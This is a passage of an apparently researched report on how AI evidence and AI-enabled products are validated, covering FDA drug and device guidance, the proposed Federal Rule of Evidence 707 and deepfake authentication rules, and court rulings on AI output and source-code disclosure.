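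The biotechnology group BIO pointed out that sponsors often use models from outside vendors and cannot fully inspect them, a problem most deployers share. BIO asked the FDA to find ways to get the information it needs while protecting the vendors' secrets. A sponsor can complete the first three steps and run a black-box study without seeing inside the model, but it cannot describe the training data of a high-risk model unless the vendor cooperates.

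Some companies seem to have responded by doing too much. Tala Fakhouri, who co-wrote the trial-size paper, worked on the guidance at the FDA and now advises drug companies at Parexel, a firm that runs clinical trials. In Trang (2026), *A former AI regulator, now in industry*, she describes companies that read the guidance as conservatively as possible because they fear inspections. One tried to apply software rules from 2002 to AI. Under those rules, a company that used Anthropic's Claude to translate code between programming languages would have to show, with screenshots of every click, that Claude did so the same way each time. Fakhouri called this "insane" for a tool whose output varies. She wants the FDA to publish more worked examples.

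Her account is one adviser's impression, but there is little public evidence to test it against. She said in Eglovitch (2025), *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*, that the FDA's drug centre has received more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016. However, most of that period came before the draft. Baser (2026) found no documented case, in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, of a regulator accepting or rejecting an AI-derived endpoint (an outcome measure in a study) as such. A sponsor preparing a showing therefore has the seven steps but few public examples of a showing that passed or failed.

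The guidance was still a draft in September 2026, according to Baser, and *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* called it a draft in November. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year. Even a final version would be a nonbinding recommendation. The FDA (2026) now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI under an executive order, so a search for the guidance may need that term too.

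### A vague statement and a testable one

Language models make the context of use harder to state, because the same model can do so many different tasks. Suppose a drug company uses one to sort reports of side effects. In this invented example, the company first describes the use as follows:

> The system uses a large language model to help safety staff process side-effect reports accurately and efficiently, with human oversight.

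Hardly any test result could contradict this statement. The company could test the model on summarising short, well-written reports and call the result accurate processing. "Human oversight" might mean that an officer reads every report, or that one is available if somebody complains. The FDA could not rate the model's influence without knowing which was meant.

A better statement would be:

> The model reads reports about Drug C written in English by patients and doctors in the United States. It labels each report "possibly serious" or "not serious". "Serious" means that the patient died, was admitted to hospital or suffered lasting disability. A safety officer reads every "possibly serious" report the same day and all others within 30 days. Nobody checks a label before the officer reads the report. Reports in other languages go straight to an officer. Staff do not use the model to judge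 whether the drug caused the harm.

The company can now collect past reports of this kind, have experienced officers label them, and count the model's mistakes. Missing a serious report could delay a warning by up to 30 days while other patients keep taking the drug, so the decision consequence is high. The model's influence is also high, because its label alone determines which reports wait.

The statement also shows which mistakes to count. Suppose the company receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 500 are serious. The model misses 10 of these and wrongly flags 950 harmless reports, so it labels 90.4% of all reports correctly. A useless program that labelled every report "not serious" would score 95% and miss all 500 serious ones. At ten minutes each, the 950 false alarms would take up about 158 hours of officers' time a year, which the company may willingly spend to miss only 2% of serious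 reports. It should therefore set one acceptance limit for missed serious reports and a separate, looser one for false alarms.

If the model misses too many, the company can have officers read all reports within two days instead of 30, which would shorten the time anyone relies on the label alone.

The company has to enforce the last sentence of the statement. If an officer asks the model whether Drug C caused a patient's liver failure, it will probably give a fluent answer, but the sorting test provides no evidence that the answer is right. The company has to block such questions or test the model on them too.

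## What a party must show a court

A party that calls an expert witness in a US federal court must persuade the judge that the testimony is probably reliable before the jury can hear it. No rule clearly requires the same for an AI system's conclusion when no expert presents it. Since 2023, the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has been considering whether to write such a rule.

### The judge as gatekeeper

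The Supreme Court set the modern test for expert testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers had taken. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies and found none that linked the drug to birth defects. The families offered eight experts who said the drug could cause birth defects, based on animal experiments, its chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the earlier studies.

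The lower courts excluded the eight because scientists did not generally accept their methods, a test that dates from *Frye v. United States* (1923). The Supreme Court replaced that test in federal courts. It told judges to act as gatekeepers and examine the method itself, and it listed factors to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it, for example before publication
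- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

Judges may give these factors whatever weight suits the case, and the Court set no maximum error rate. For AI, general acceptance is probably the least informative of the five. Scientists may accept face recognition in general even though nobody has tested the version a particular police force uses. Some states, including New York and Washington, still apply the *Frye* test.

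Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the federal requirements. The party offering an expert must show the court that it is more likely than not that:

- (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact
- (b) the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data
- (c) the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

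Suppose an expert presents a face match made from a blurred security-camera still. Good test results on passport photographs would help with (c), but the party could still fail on (d), because those results do not show that the program works on a blurred still like this one. The party could also fail on (b) if the still contains too little detail to compare.

The words "more likely than not" entered Rule 702 in December 2023. The Supreme Court had adopted that standard in 1987, but many judges were leaving weaknesses in an expert's data or reasoning for the jury to weigh, when they should have first decided whether to admit the testimony. In May 2026, as Furman reported, the committee unanimously recommended publishing a similar change to Rule 104(a), which covers the preliminary questions a judge decides about evidence. The amended rule would state what is already the law, that the party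 offering the evidence must establish the necessary facts by a preponderance unless another rule sets a different standard.

### The lower threshold for authenticity

Rule 901 also requires a party to offer evidence, but only enough to support a finding that an item is what the party claims it is. A technician who testifies "this is the page the program printed on 4 March" has probably authenticated the page, even if the name on it is wrong.

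Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". This resembles a test of reliability, but the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the result accurate. If each side has an equally good test of the program and the two tests disagree, the party offering the output can meet Rule 901 and fail Rule 702. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate from a qualified person can replace the witness.

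The law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines his proposal using federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. The evidence committee would keep the rule but has proposed clarifying that meeting it is not enough when AI output replaces an expert's opinion.

### AI output without an expert

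An expert who relies on an AI system has to defend that reliance under Rule 702, but a witness who is not an expert may not have to. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, who writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. Rule 701 stops non-expert witnesses from giving opinions that need specialised knowledge, but the officer can reply that the opinion is ChatGPT's.

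Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, described a more realistic case to the committee. Police use a tool called Cellebrite to copy a phone's contents. She accepted that a plain copy may not need an expert. But if the police then feed the copy into an AI tool that infers the owner's main contacts, the tool is doing an analyst's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee on AI evidence, said a judge could now admit such an inference through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

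The Department of Justice replied that the problem is still hypothetical. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Owens said that defenders are already seeing AI evidence of this kind. It is hard to tell how common such evidence is, since most criminal cases end in guilty pleas and a judge may admit a printout without writing an opinion. Rule 611 is also a weak substitute for Rule 702, because it lets a judge ask for proof of reliability, whereas under Rule 702 the party loses if it doesn't provide any.

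### The progress of proposed Rule 707

The committee's first draft of Rule 707 covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if a human witness would have needed to qualify as an expert to give the same conclusion. That evidence had to meet Rule 702(a)–(d). The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

The public could comment on the draft from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held hearings on 15 and 29 January and received more than 70 written comments, according to its agenda book (2026). Of the 59 that arrived by the deadline, three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Critics complained that "machine-generated" could cover emails and faxes, that nobody could tell which instruments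 were simple, and that the rule might encourage parties to do without experts.

The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, prepared three revisions. The strictest required an expert to testify at trial, where the other side could cross-examine them. Another required an expert only to satisfy the judge. Members preferred the most flexible version, which ordinarily requires the party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Roth read "provide" as allowing a written statement from the expert, which would make the requirement cheaper to meet.

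The redraft also requires reasonable notice to the other side. It exempts facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Lawyers could still argue over whether this definition covers software that applies a fixed statistical formula to DNA. Roth had suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording seems better, because a jury needs the same protection from a wrong conclusion whatever kind of program produced it.

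On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment yet. It wanted to hear first from engineers and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting, held in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel on deepfakes that opened the meeting, but mentions no decision to move either AI rule forward. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, which is a journalist's assessment and not a vote.

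Even if the committee revives Rule 707, no version could take effect for more than three years, Bloomberg Law calculated in May in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

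### What a judge would consider under the redraft

The draft note to the revised rule lists what judges would usually consider. The note is not binding, but a deployer can already use it to prepare for a hearing under Rule 702.

The judge would first consider whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represent the population in the case. If the suspect is 15 and the developer trained a face-matching program almost entirely on adults, the other side will object. The deployer may not know what the training data contained, but it can partly make up for this by testing the program on teenagers. Such a test is better evidence than the makeup of the training data, because a program trained on representative data can still perform badly.

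The next consideration is whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances "sufficiently similar" to the case. The committee does not define similarity, so the deployer should identify the conditions that make the program's errors more common, such as low resolution, a steep camera angle or a large database, and show that the test included them.

The judge would also ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. For a face search, the police should save the original still, every edited copy, the software version, the settings and the full list of candidates on the day of the search. If the developer later updates an online service, repeating the search may give a different list, and nobody will be able to tell whether the first one was a mistake.

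Fourth, the judge would ask whether people outside the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party can access it, for example through "meaningfully available research licenses". A research licence lets outside scientists run the software on their own test cases. "Meaningfully" matters because a developer could offer a licence that costs too much or forbids scientists to publish bad results.

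Finally, the judge would consider whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, including the kind a human expert would have to disclose. An expert witness in a federal civil case normally provides a report that gives each opinion, the reasons for it and the data considered. For AI output, the equivalent would include the prompt or image the deployer entered, the complete answer and the test results that support relying on it.

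Many AI systems cannot fully meet this last demand because nobody can trace how they reached a particular answer. Developers train a model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its answers improve, and they usually cannot explain what each number contributes. The draft note attributes the difficulty to machines that have "developed the ability to program itself", which is a poor description of training.

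The committee says that if nobody can explain such a system's process, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

Since hardly any modern AI system is fully explainable, courts would decide most disputes on the validation studies. This is sensible, because people can't fully explain how they recognise a face either, and a measured error rate is better evidence than a persuasive account of the method. Still, an explanation can reveal a mistake in a particular case that an average error rate hides. For example, a program might have matched two photographs because both men wore the same cap. A party that can't explain its system should at least rerun the search with the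 cap covered.

If the court admits the output, the opponent could still present contrary studies or show that the program has given inconsistent answers. Jurors cannot watch a program struggle under cross-examination as they can an expert. The committee suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

### Arguments about the rule

The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that it was time for a rule because parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise and limited government, supported the aim but asked the committee to reject the first draft. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), it predicted that the text would encourage unreliable evidence. Its concern is understandable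 because a rule on how to offer AI output without an expert may seem to encourage parties to do so.

Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360. She is right about the current rules, and the redraft answers much of the objection by making an expert the normal requirement. According to Lexvisio (2026), an expert-witness referral service, some comments also warned that the first draft would cause too much satellite litigation, meaning side disputes that delay the main case. Rule 702 already causes such disputes over human experts, and a party could avoid some of them by sharing its test results early.

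Other critics want standards written for machines. Testimony in the January hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objects to making judges translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. Capra answered that an expert who used AI would then face two different tests, one for the software and one for the expert's own opinion. The draft note's list is a reasonable compromise because it keeps a single legal test and gives judges a guide to what to look for in software.

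Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, and judges exclude it unless an exception applies. The federal rules currently count only a person's assertions as statements, so a chatbot's answer is not hearsay. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

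If AI statements were treated as hearsay, a judge could stop the officer from repeating ChatGPT's accusation without holding a hearing on how often ChatGPT is wrong. Experts could still use AI, since Rule 703 lets them rely on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably do so. But a well-tested program's output would be excluded by default, just like an untested one's. An exception for tested systems would solve this, but the judge would then have to decide what counts as adequate testing, which is the question Rule 707 was meant to answer.

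### A different burden for suspected deepfakes

The committee's draft Rule 901(c) covers recordings and other items that one party presents as genuine and the other calls AI fabrications. The objector would first have to produce some evidence of fabrication, and only then would the other party have to prove that the item is probably authentic. Rule 707, by contrast, would require the party offering AI output to prove its reliability from the start.

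The first stage exists because parties offer huge numbers of photographs and recordings, and most are real. If a bare accusation were enough, a defendant could delay any trial by calling a video fake. The second stage is stricter than the ordinary rule, under which a witness who says "that is him in the video" usually provides enough authentication. According to the draft note, that testimony would not ordinarily be enough after a credible challenge, because a good fake can deceive someone who knows the person well.

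Shapiro asked how an objector could make the first showing if nobody can detect a good deepfake. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the Boston meeting that she does not expect science to provide a way to detect AI images. Capra has proposed listing eight kinds of evidence that an objector could use, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and the offering party's known use of AI tools. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. The others concern the file's history and outside facts that contradict it.

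An objector may already have some of this evidence. A man who appears in a fake video knows where he was that evening and can look for a receipt. The sub-postmasters had no such evidence of Horizon's faults. So it makes more sense to ask an objector to produce evidence first when the dispute is over a suspected deepfake than when it is over an AI system's conclusion. The party offering a recording should still have to hand over the original file early, since several of Capra's signs are visible only in it.

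In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges, and only 15 of the 931 who replied had encountered a deepfake challenge. The survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. In one Texas case, an informant's fabricated recording led to another person's indictment, which prosecutors later dropped. The fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Brinsa cautions that nobody has established that AI produced the recording.

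Courts have divided over this question. Capra told the committee about a New York appeals court that excluded a video as an insufficiently authenticated deepfake. The dissenting judge objected that the majority was making parties prove that every video is real. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. A third court let the jury weigh a defendant's claim that a video of a sexual assault was fake. Draft Rule 901(c) would have all three courts answer the same two questions in the same order.

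In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). In its guidance, the Canadian Judicial Council warns judges about the "liar's dividend", the benefit a dishonest person gains when the public knows that any recording might be fake.

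### How courts have ruled on AI output

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a case about a family trust in New York, a beneficiary's expert had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot, to check his calculation of the trust's losses from a trustee's decisions. The expert could not remember what he had typed, and he could not explain how Copilot worked or where its figures came from.

The judge himself asked Copilot on three court computers how much $250,000 in a particular investment fund would have grown to between 2004 and 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The question has one correct answer, and nobody could say which figure was closest to it, though a difference of about 0.3% might not matter in a rough estimate. The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing.

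A federal court in New York was more lenient in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a lawsuit over a tool whose head had come off its handle. The plaintiff's expert had asked ChatGPT about the best way to attach the head only after finishing his own analysis, and the judge let him testify. In the terms the FDA uses for drug submissions, ChatGPT had very little influence on the expert's opinion, so its reliability hardly mattered.

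In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a man charged with killing three people outside a bar near Seattle claimed self-defence. His lawyers offered a phone video that a videographer had enhanced with AI software. According to the prosecution's expert, the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and the software had added and removed detail. The videographer did not know what the developer had trained the software on. The judge excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts did not accept the method, and because it showed what the software "thinks" should be there. The ruling did not cover the original recording, whose pixels came from a camera.

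The court in *State v. Archambault* (2024) likewise excluded a face match, because the prosecution had not shown that the technology was reliable enough for trial. Minnesota, Washington and New York all use a version of the *Frye* test, so these rulings don't show exactly what a federal judge would decide. But the parties offering the evidence in *Weber* and *Puloka* would have struggled under *Daubert* too, because neither witness could give an error rate for the tool on the task he had used it for.

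### What the other side may inspect

An opponent needs some access to the system or to the tests to challenge an error rate. Two New Jersey appeals court decisions show how much a court may order a party to disclose.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA. It calculates how much more probable the mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. The defence wanted to read the source code. The developer, Cybergenetics, replied that the code was a trade secret, that published validation studies proved the program reliable, and that one person would need eight and a half years to read its 170,000 lines. The company offered a supervised inspection at which the defence expert could take only handwritten notes and would face $1 million in liability if the code leaked.

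The appeals court ordered Cybergenetics to provide the code and related documents, including test records and bug reports, under a protective order, which lets the defence team use confidential material in the case but forbids them to share it. The court told judges to consider whether the defence has a rational basis for its request, how specific the request is, and how to protect the developer's property. It noted that a coding error in STRmix, a competing program, had affected 60 cases in Australia. Validation studies can miss such an error if it appears only with an unusual mixture of DNA, and reading the code may reveal it.

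*State v. Arteaga* (2023) extended disclosure to a face match that the prosecution did not plan to show the jury. Police investigating an armed robbery in New Jersey sent footage to the New York Police Department, whose face search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him out of photographs. The appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose the information the defence needed to test the search. The defence had asked for the software's name and error rates, the original and edited photographs, and the other candidates. The court reasoned that a faulty search could have led the police to the wrong man, and that the defence was entitled to argue this to the jury.

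Willie Lynch asked for much less in Florida. He argued on appeal that prosecutors should have given him the other photographs that FACES had returned. The court rejected his claim in 2018 because he could not show that the people in those photographs resembled the man in the detective's pictures. He had no way to show this, since he had never seen the photographs. The New Jersey approach is fairer, and producing a list of candidates takes the police almost no effort.

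The trade-secret argument has some merit. A leaked program can destroy a small company's business, and a developer that fears leaks may refuse to work with courts at all. But protective orders usually protect trade secrets well enough in commercial lawsuits between direct competitors, and a defence expert in a murder trial poses less of a threat than a competitor's engineer. If a developer still refuses to disclose its program, the judge can exclude the output, so that the secrecy disadvantages the party who chose the system.

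Source code would be less useful for a modern AI system than it was in *Pickett*. A face-matching program's code describes how to run the model, but the program's errors come mostly from numbers the model learned in training, which nobody can read as instructions. The defence would learn more by running the program. It could submit the same still at different brightness levels, add photographs of people who look like the defendant, and check whether the defendant stays at the top of the list. Developers can allow this without revealing any code by giving the defence's expert an account on the system for a few weeks.

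A police force's contract should therefore require the developer to allow defence experts this access and to keep old versions of the software available for as long as defendants can appeal.

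## What a manufacturer must show a medical regulator

The FDA examines medical software before anyone may sell it, whereas courts usually examine AI output after someone has relied on it. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's overview of health AI (2025). The total number of AI devices authorised by the FDA reached 1,250 during 2025, according to Medical Device Network.

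### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors. Most Class I devices need no FDA review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most diagnostic AI. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers.

Most AI devices reach the market through *510(k) clearance*. The manufacturer must show that its device is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate device* already legally on the US market. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if that doesn't raise different questions about safety or effectiveness and the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

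For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the manufacturer usually tests the program on stored scans that experts have labelled. The FDA also commonly recommends a multi-reader study, in which several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. The analysis allows for chance differences between radiologists as well as between scans. The American College of Radiology (ACR) notes that the rules for this software demand "improved reader performance" but do not explicitly require such a study.

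Newer kinds of AI can use the 510(k) route too. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that DeepHealth received clearance in September 2026 for chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large general model that companies adapt to particular tasks. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. This design makes equivalence easier to argue, because the medical decisions follow rules that a reviewer can read.

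A device with no suitable predicate falls into class III automatically, even if its risk is modest. Its manufacturer can then ask for *De Novo classification*. It must show that general rules (such as those on manufacturing quality) and any *special controls* the FDA writes for this type of device give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it moves the device to class I or II, and competitors can use it as a predicate.

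*Premarket approval* is the route for devices that stay in class III. The manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective, without relying on a predicate, and normally needs clinical trials to do so. The FDA approved ImageChecker, an early program for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, this way in 1998. Approval did not guarantee a benefit in practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with such software and 130,000 read without it. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. The study was not randomised, so the software may not have caused the small difference, but there was no sign that it helped. In 2020 the FDA moved several kinds of detection software, including programs for mammograms,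 to class II, which allowed their manufacturers to use the 510(k) route.

### Special controls in a De Novo order

GI Genius watches the live video during a colonoscopy and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The FDA authorised it through De Novo classification in 2021. The main evidence was a randomised trial of about 700 patients in Italy. The main analysis covered 263 patients who had come for routine screening or surveillance. Doctors found a cancer or an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 55.1% of those examined with GI Genius and 42.0% of those examined without it.

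In January 2023 the FDA (2023) published the order that puts this type of software in class II. The special controls, which are now in *Section 876.1520* of the federal regulations, require:

- clinical testing that shows the device performs as intended, including how well it detects lesions and what adverse events occur
- laboratory testing of the algorithm by itself, of any loss of image quality and of any delay to the video
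- a usability assessment showing that the intended users can work with it safely and correctly
- electrical, mechanical and thermal safety tests of any hardware, and tests for electromagnetic interference
- software verification, validation and hazard analysis, with a detailed technical description
- labelling that includes instructions, compatibility information and a summary of the clinical testing.

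Some of these requirements address dangers specific to the device. For example, if the software delays the video by half a second, the doctor is steering the instrument using an outdated picture.

The order sets no minimum detection rate and does not require a randomised trial, so a later manufacturer can propose a weaker clinical study and argue that it is enough. The manufacturer must still do clinical testing, because the special controls apply to every device of the type, including those cleared by comparison with GI Genius.

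A similar order of 30 November 2026 covers software that searches the video from a swallowed camera capsule. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists algorithm failure and false positives among the risks that the order's special controls address. The definition in FDA's *Product Classification* covers recorded video only, and the software picks out images for a clinician to review. A missed lesion could matter more than in a live colonoscopy, because a capsule takes tens of thousands of pictures and a clinician who looks only at the selected ones will not see what the software left out.

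The capsule classification had applied since December 2023, almost three years before the order appeared. In June, the FDA (2026) published another order, for software that takes measurements from medical images, though that classification had applied since February 2023. A company or hospital may therefore have to look for a new device type's special controls in the FDA's decision letter to the first manufacturer.

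### Chains of predicates

A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Suppose device D's maker compares it with C, C's maker compared it with B, and B's maker compared it with A. Perhaps only A's maker ran a study in patients, or none of the four makers did.

Performance can slip a little with each new device. Suppose device A finds 95% of tumours, and the FDA accepts each new device as equivalent if it finds at most two percentage points fewer than its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with. B could then find 93%, C 91%, and the fifth device after A only 85%. The FDA would probably have rejected that device if it had been compared directly with A. Holding every new device to a fixed minimum detection rate, or comparing it with A as well as its predicate, would prevent this.

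A device's task can also differ from its predicate's. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA had recently cleared. More than a third had an immediate predicate that did not use AI, and in radiology the AI's task often changed along the chain. Evidence that a program measures a structure accurately does little to show that a later device in the chain can recognise disease in that structure.

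The best-known failure of such a chain involved an artificial hip that DePuy recalled in 2010, after too many patients had needed a second operation. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the hip's predicates in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* and found 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades. DePuy had not had to run a clinical trial of the new combination of parts.

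Since 1990, Congress has required data on safety and effectiveness in the 510(k) process when a new device's technology differs from its predicate's, so the Supreme Court's statement in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the process "is focused on equivalence, not safety" is now somewhat too harsh. But being as safe as the predicate is reassuring only if someone has shown that the predicate is safe. In a 2023 draft guidance, the FDA advised manufacturers to choose predicates that have performed well and have had no design-related recalls. The public summary of a 510(k) clearance normally names the predicate, so a hospital can check whether it meets these criteria.

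### Data, subgroups and labels

On 7 January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what a manufacturer should include in a submission for an AI-enabled device, whichever regulatory route it takes. The FDA had not finalised the guidance by the end of 2025, so a manufacturer should check for a final version before relying on its wording. Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* reproduces the draft's table of recommended documents, which includes the user interface, labelling, risk assessment and data management.

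The manufacturer should explain where its data came from, which patients it included or left out, and how it established the correct answer for each case. If three radiologists labelled the scans, the FDA wants to know their qualifications and what happened when they disagreed. As in the drug guidance, the test data should be independent and match the intended use, including the patients and equipment.

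Under the draft, a manufacturer should also report performance by subgroup, such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, because an overall figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a mammogram program finds 92 of 100 cancers in a test. It finds only five of the ten cancers in women with very dense breast tissue, but 87 of the other 90, or almost 97%. The 92% figure would badly mislead a clinic whose patients mostly have dense tissue, although ten cases are too few to show how bad the problem is.

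The label should state that the device uses AI, what its inputs and outputs are, how well it performed and where it is known to fail. The draft includes an example of a *model card*, a short standard summary of these facts. The ACR supported the draft's aim of giving doctors more of the information they need to judge a product. The label matters to a deployer because the rest of the submission is mostly confidential.

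### The evidence behind cleared devices

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared up to July 2023. Only six summaries reported a randomised trial, and 53 reported a prospective study, which collects its cases after the study begins. Three reported patient outcomes. Nearly half did not state the study design, and 95.5% gave no patient demographics.

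These figures cover only what appears in the public summaries. The FDA may have seen subgroup results that the manufacturer left out of the public version, so the figures don't show that 95.5% of the devices had no such testing. The difference hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy a device unless the manufacturer agrees to share the results.

*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, 2024) reports randomised trials for 22 of 521 devices, a higher share than Lin's team found, and no published clinical validation for 226, or 43%. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has acknowledged that many AI devices were evaluated mainly through retrospective testing or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves in daily use.

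Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) found, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, that 60 of the 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 accounted for 182 recalls. The most common causes were wrong diagnoses or measurements, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

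Early recalls suggest that more testing before sale would have found some of the faults. The link between recalls and missing validation is weaker evidence for this than it may appear. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse tested, but they may also be more widely used, so more people could notice a fault. A recall can also be a software update that leaves the device in use. A program that misses tumours may never be recalled, because nobody checks whether its answers are correct.

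Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology firm, has petitioned the FDA to exempt certain detection and triage software from 510(k) review. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the company calling current policies "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI". The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) responded that the exemption would remove a checkpoint where reviewers often first identify problems with safety or with performance in new places.

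The studies above partly support both sides. If clearance often rests on a retrospective test, the review is less protective than its defenders imply. But without it, manufacturers would have even less reason to run that test, and hospitals would lose the public summary, which is often the only evidence they can see before negotiating.

### Risk and generative AI

Software that marks polyps accepts one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, while a chatbot accepts anything a patient types. In a passage that DHInsights quotes, the FDA suggests that tests designed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not be appropriate" for a device like the chatbot. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, asks what should replace those tests. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it sets no expectations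 for future submissions.

It begins with a way of rating risk on two axes. One axis is how independently the software acts:

1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs a person to act, for example by telling a patient to go to an emergency department.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts by itself.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output would cause if someone relied on it. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash is low on this scale, and advice on adjusting insulin is high, though both are only information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The scheme resembles the ratings of model influence and decision consequence in the FDA's drug guidance.

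The FDA would look at what the software does in practice. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it less directive. Reviewers would follow whole realistic conversations, because a chatbot can start with general information and drift into telling the patient what to do. They would also count unnecessary alarms as harm, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would not pass.

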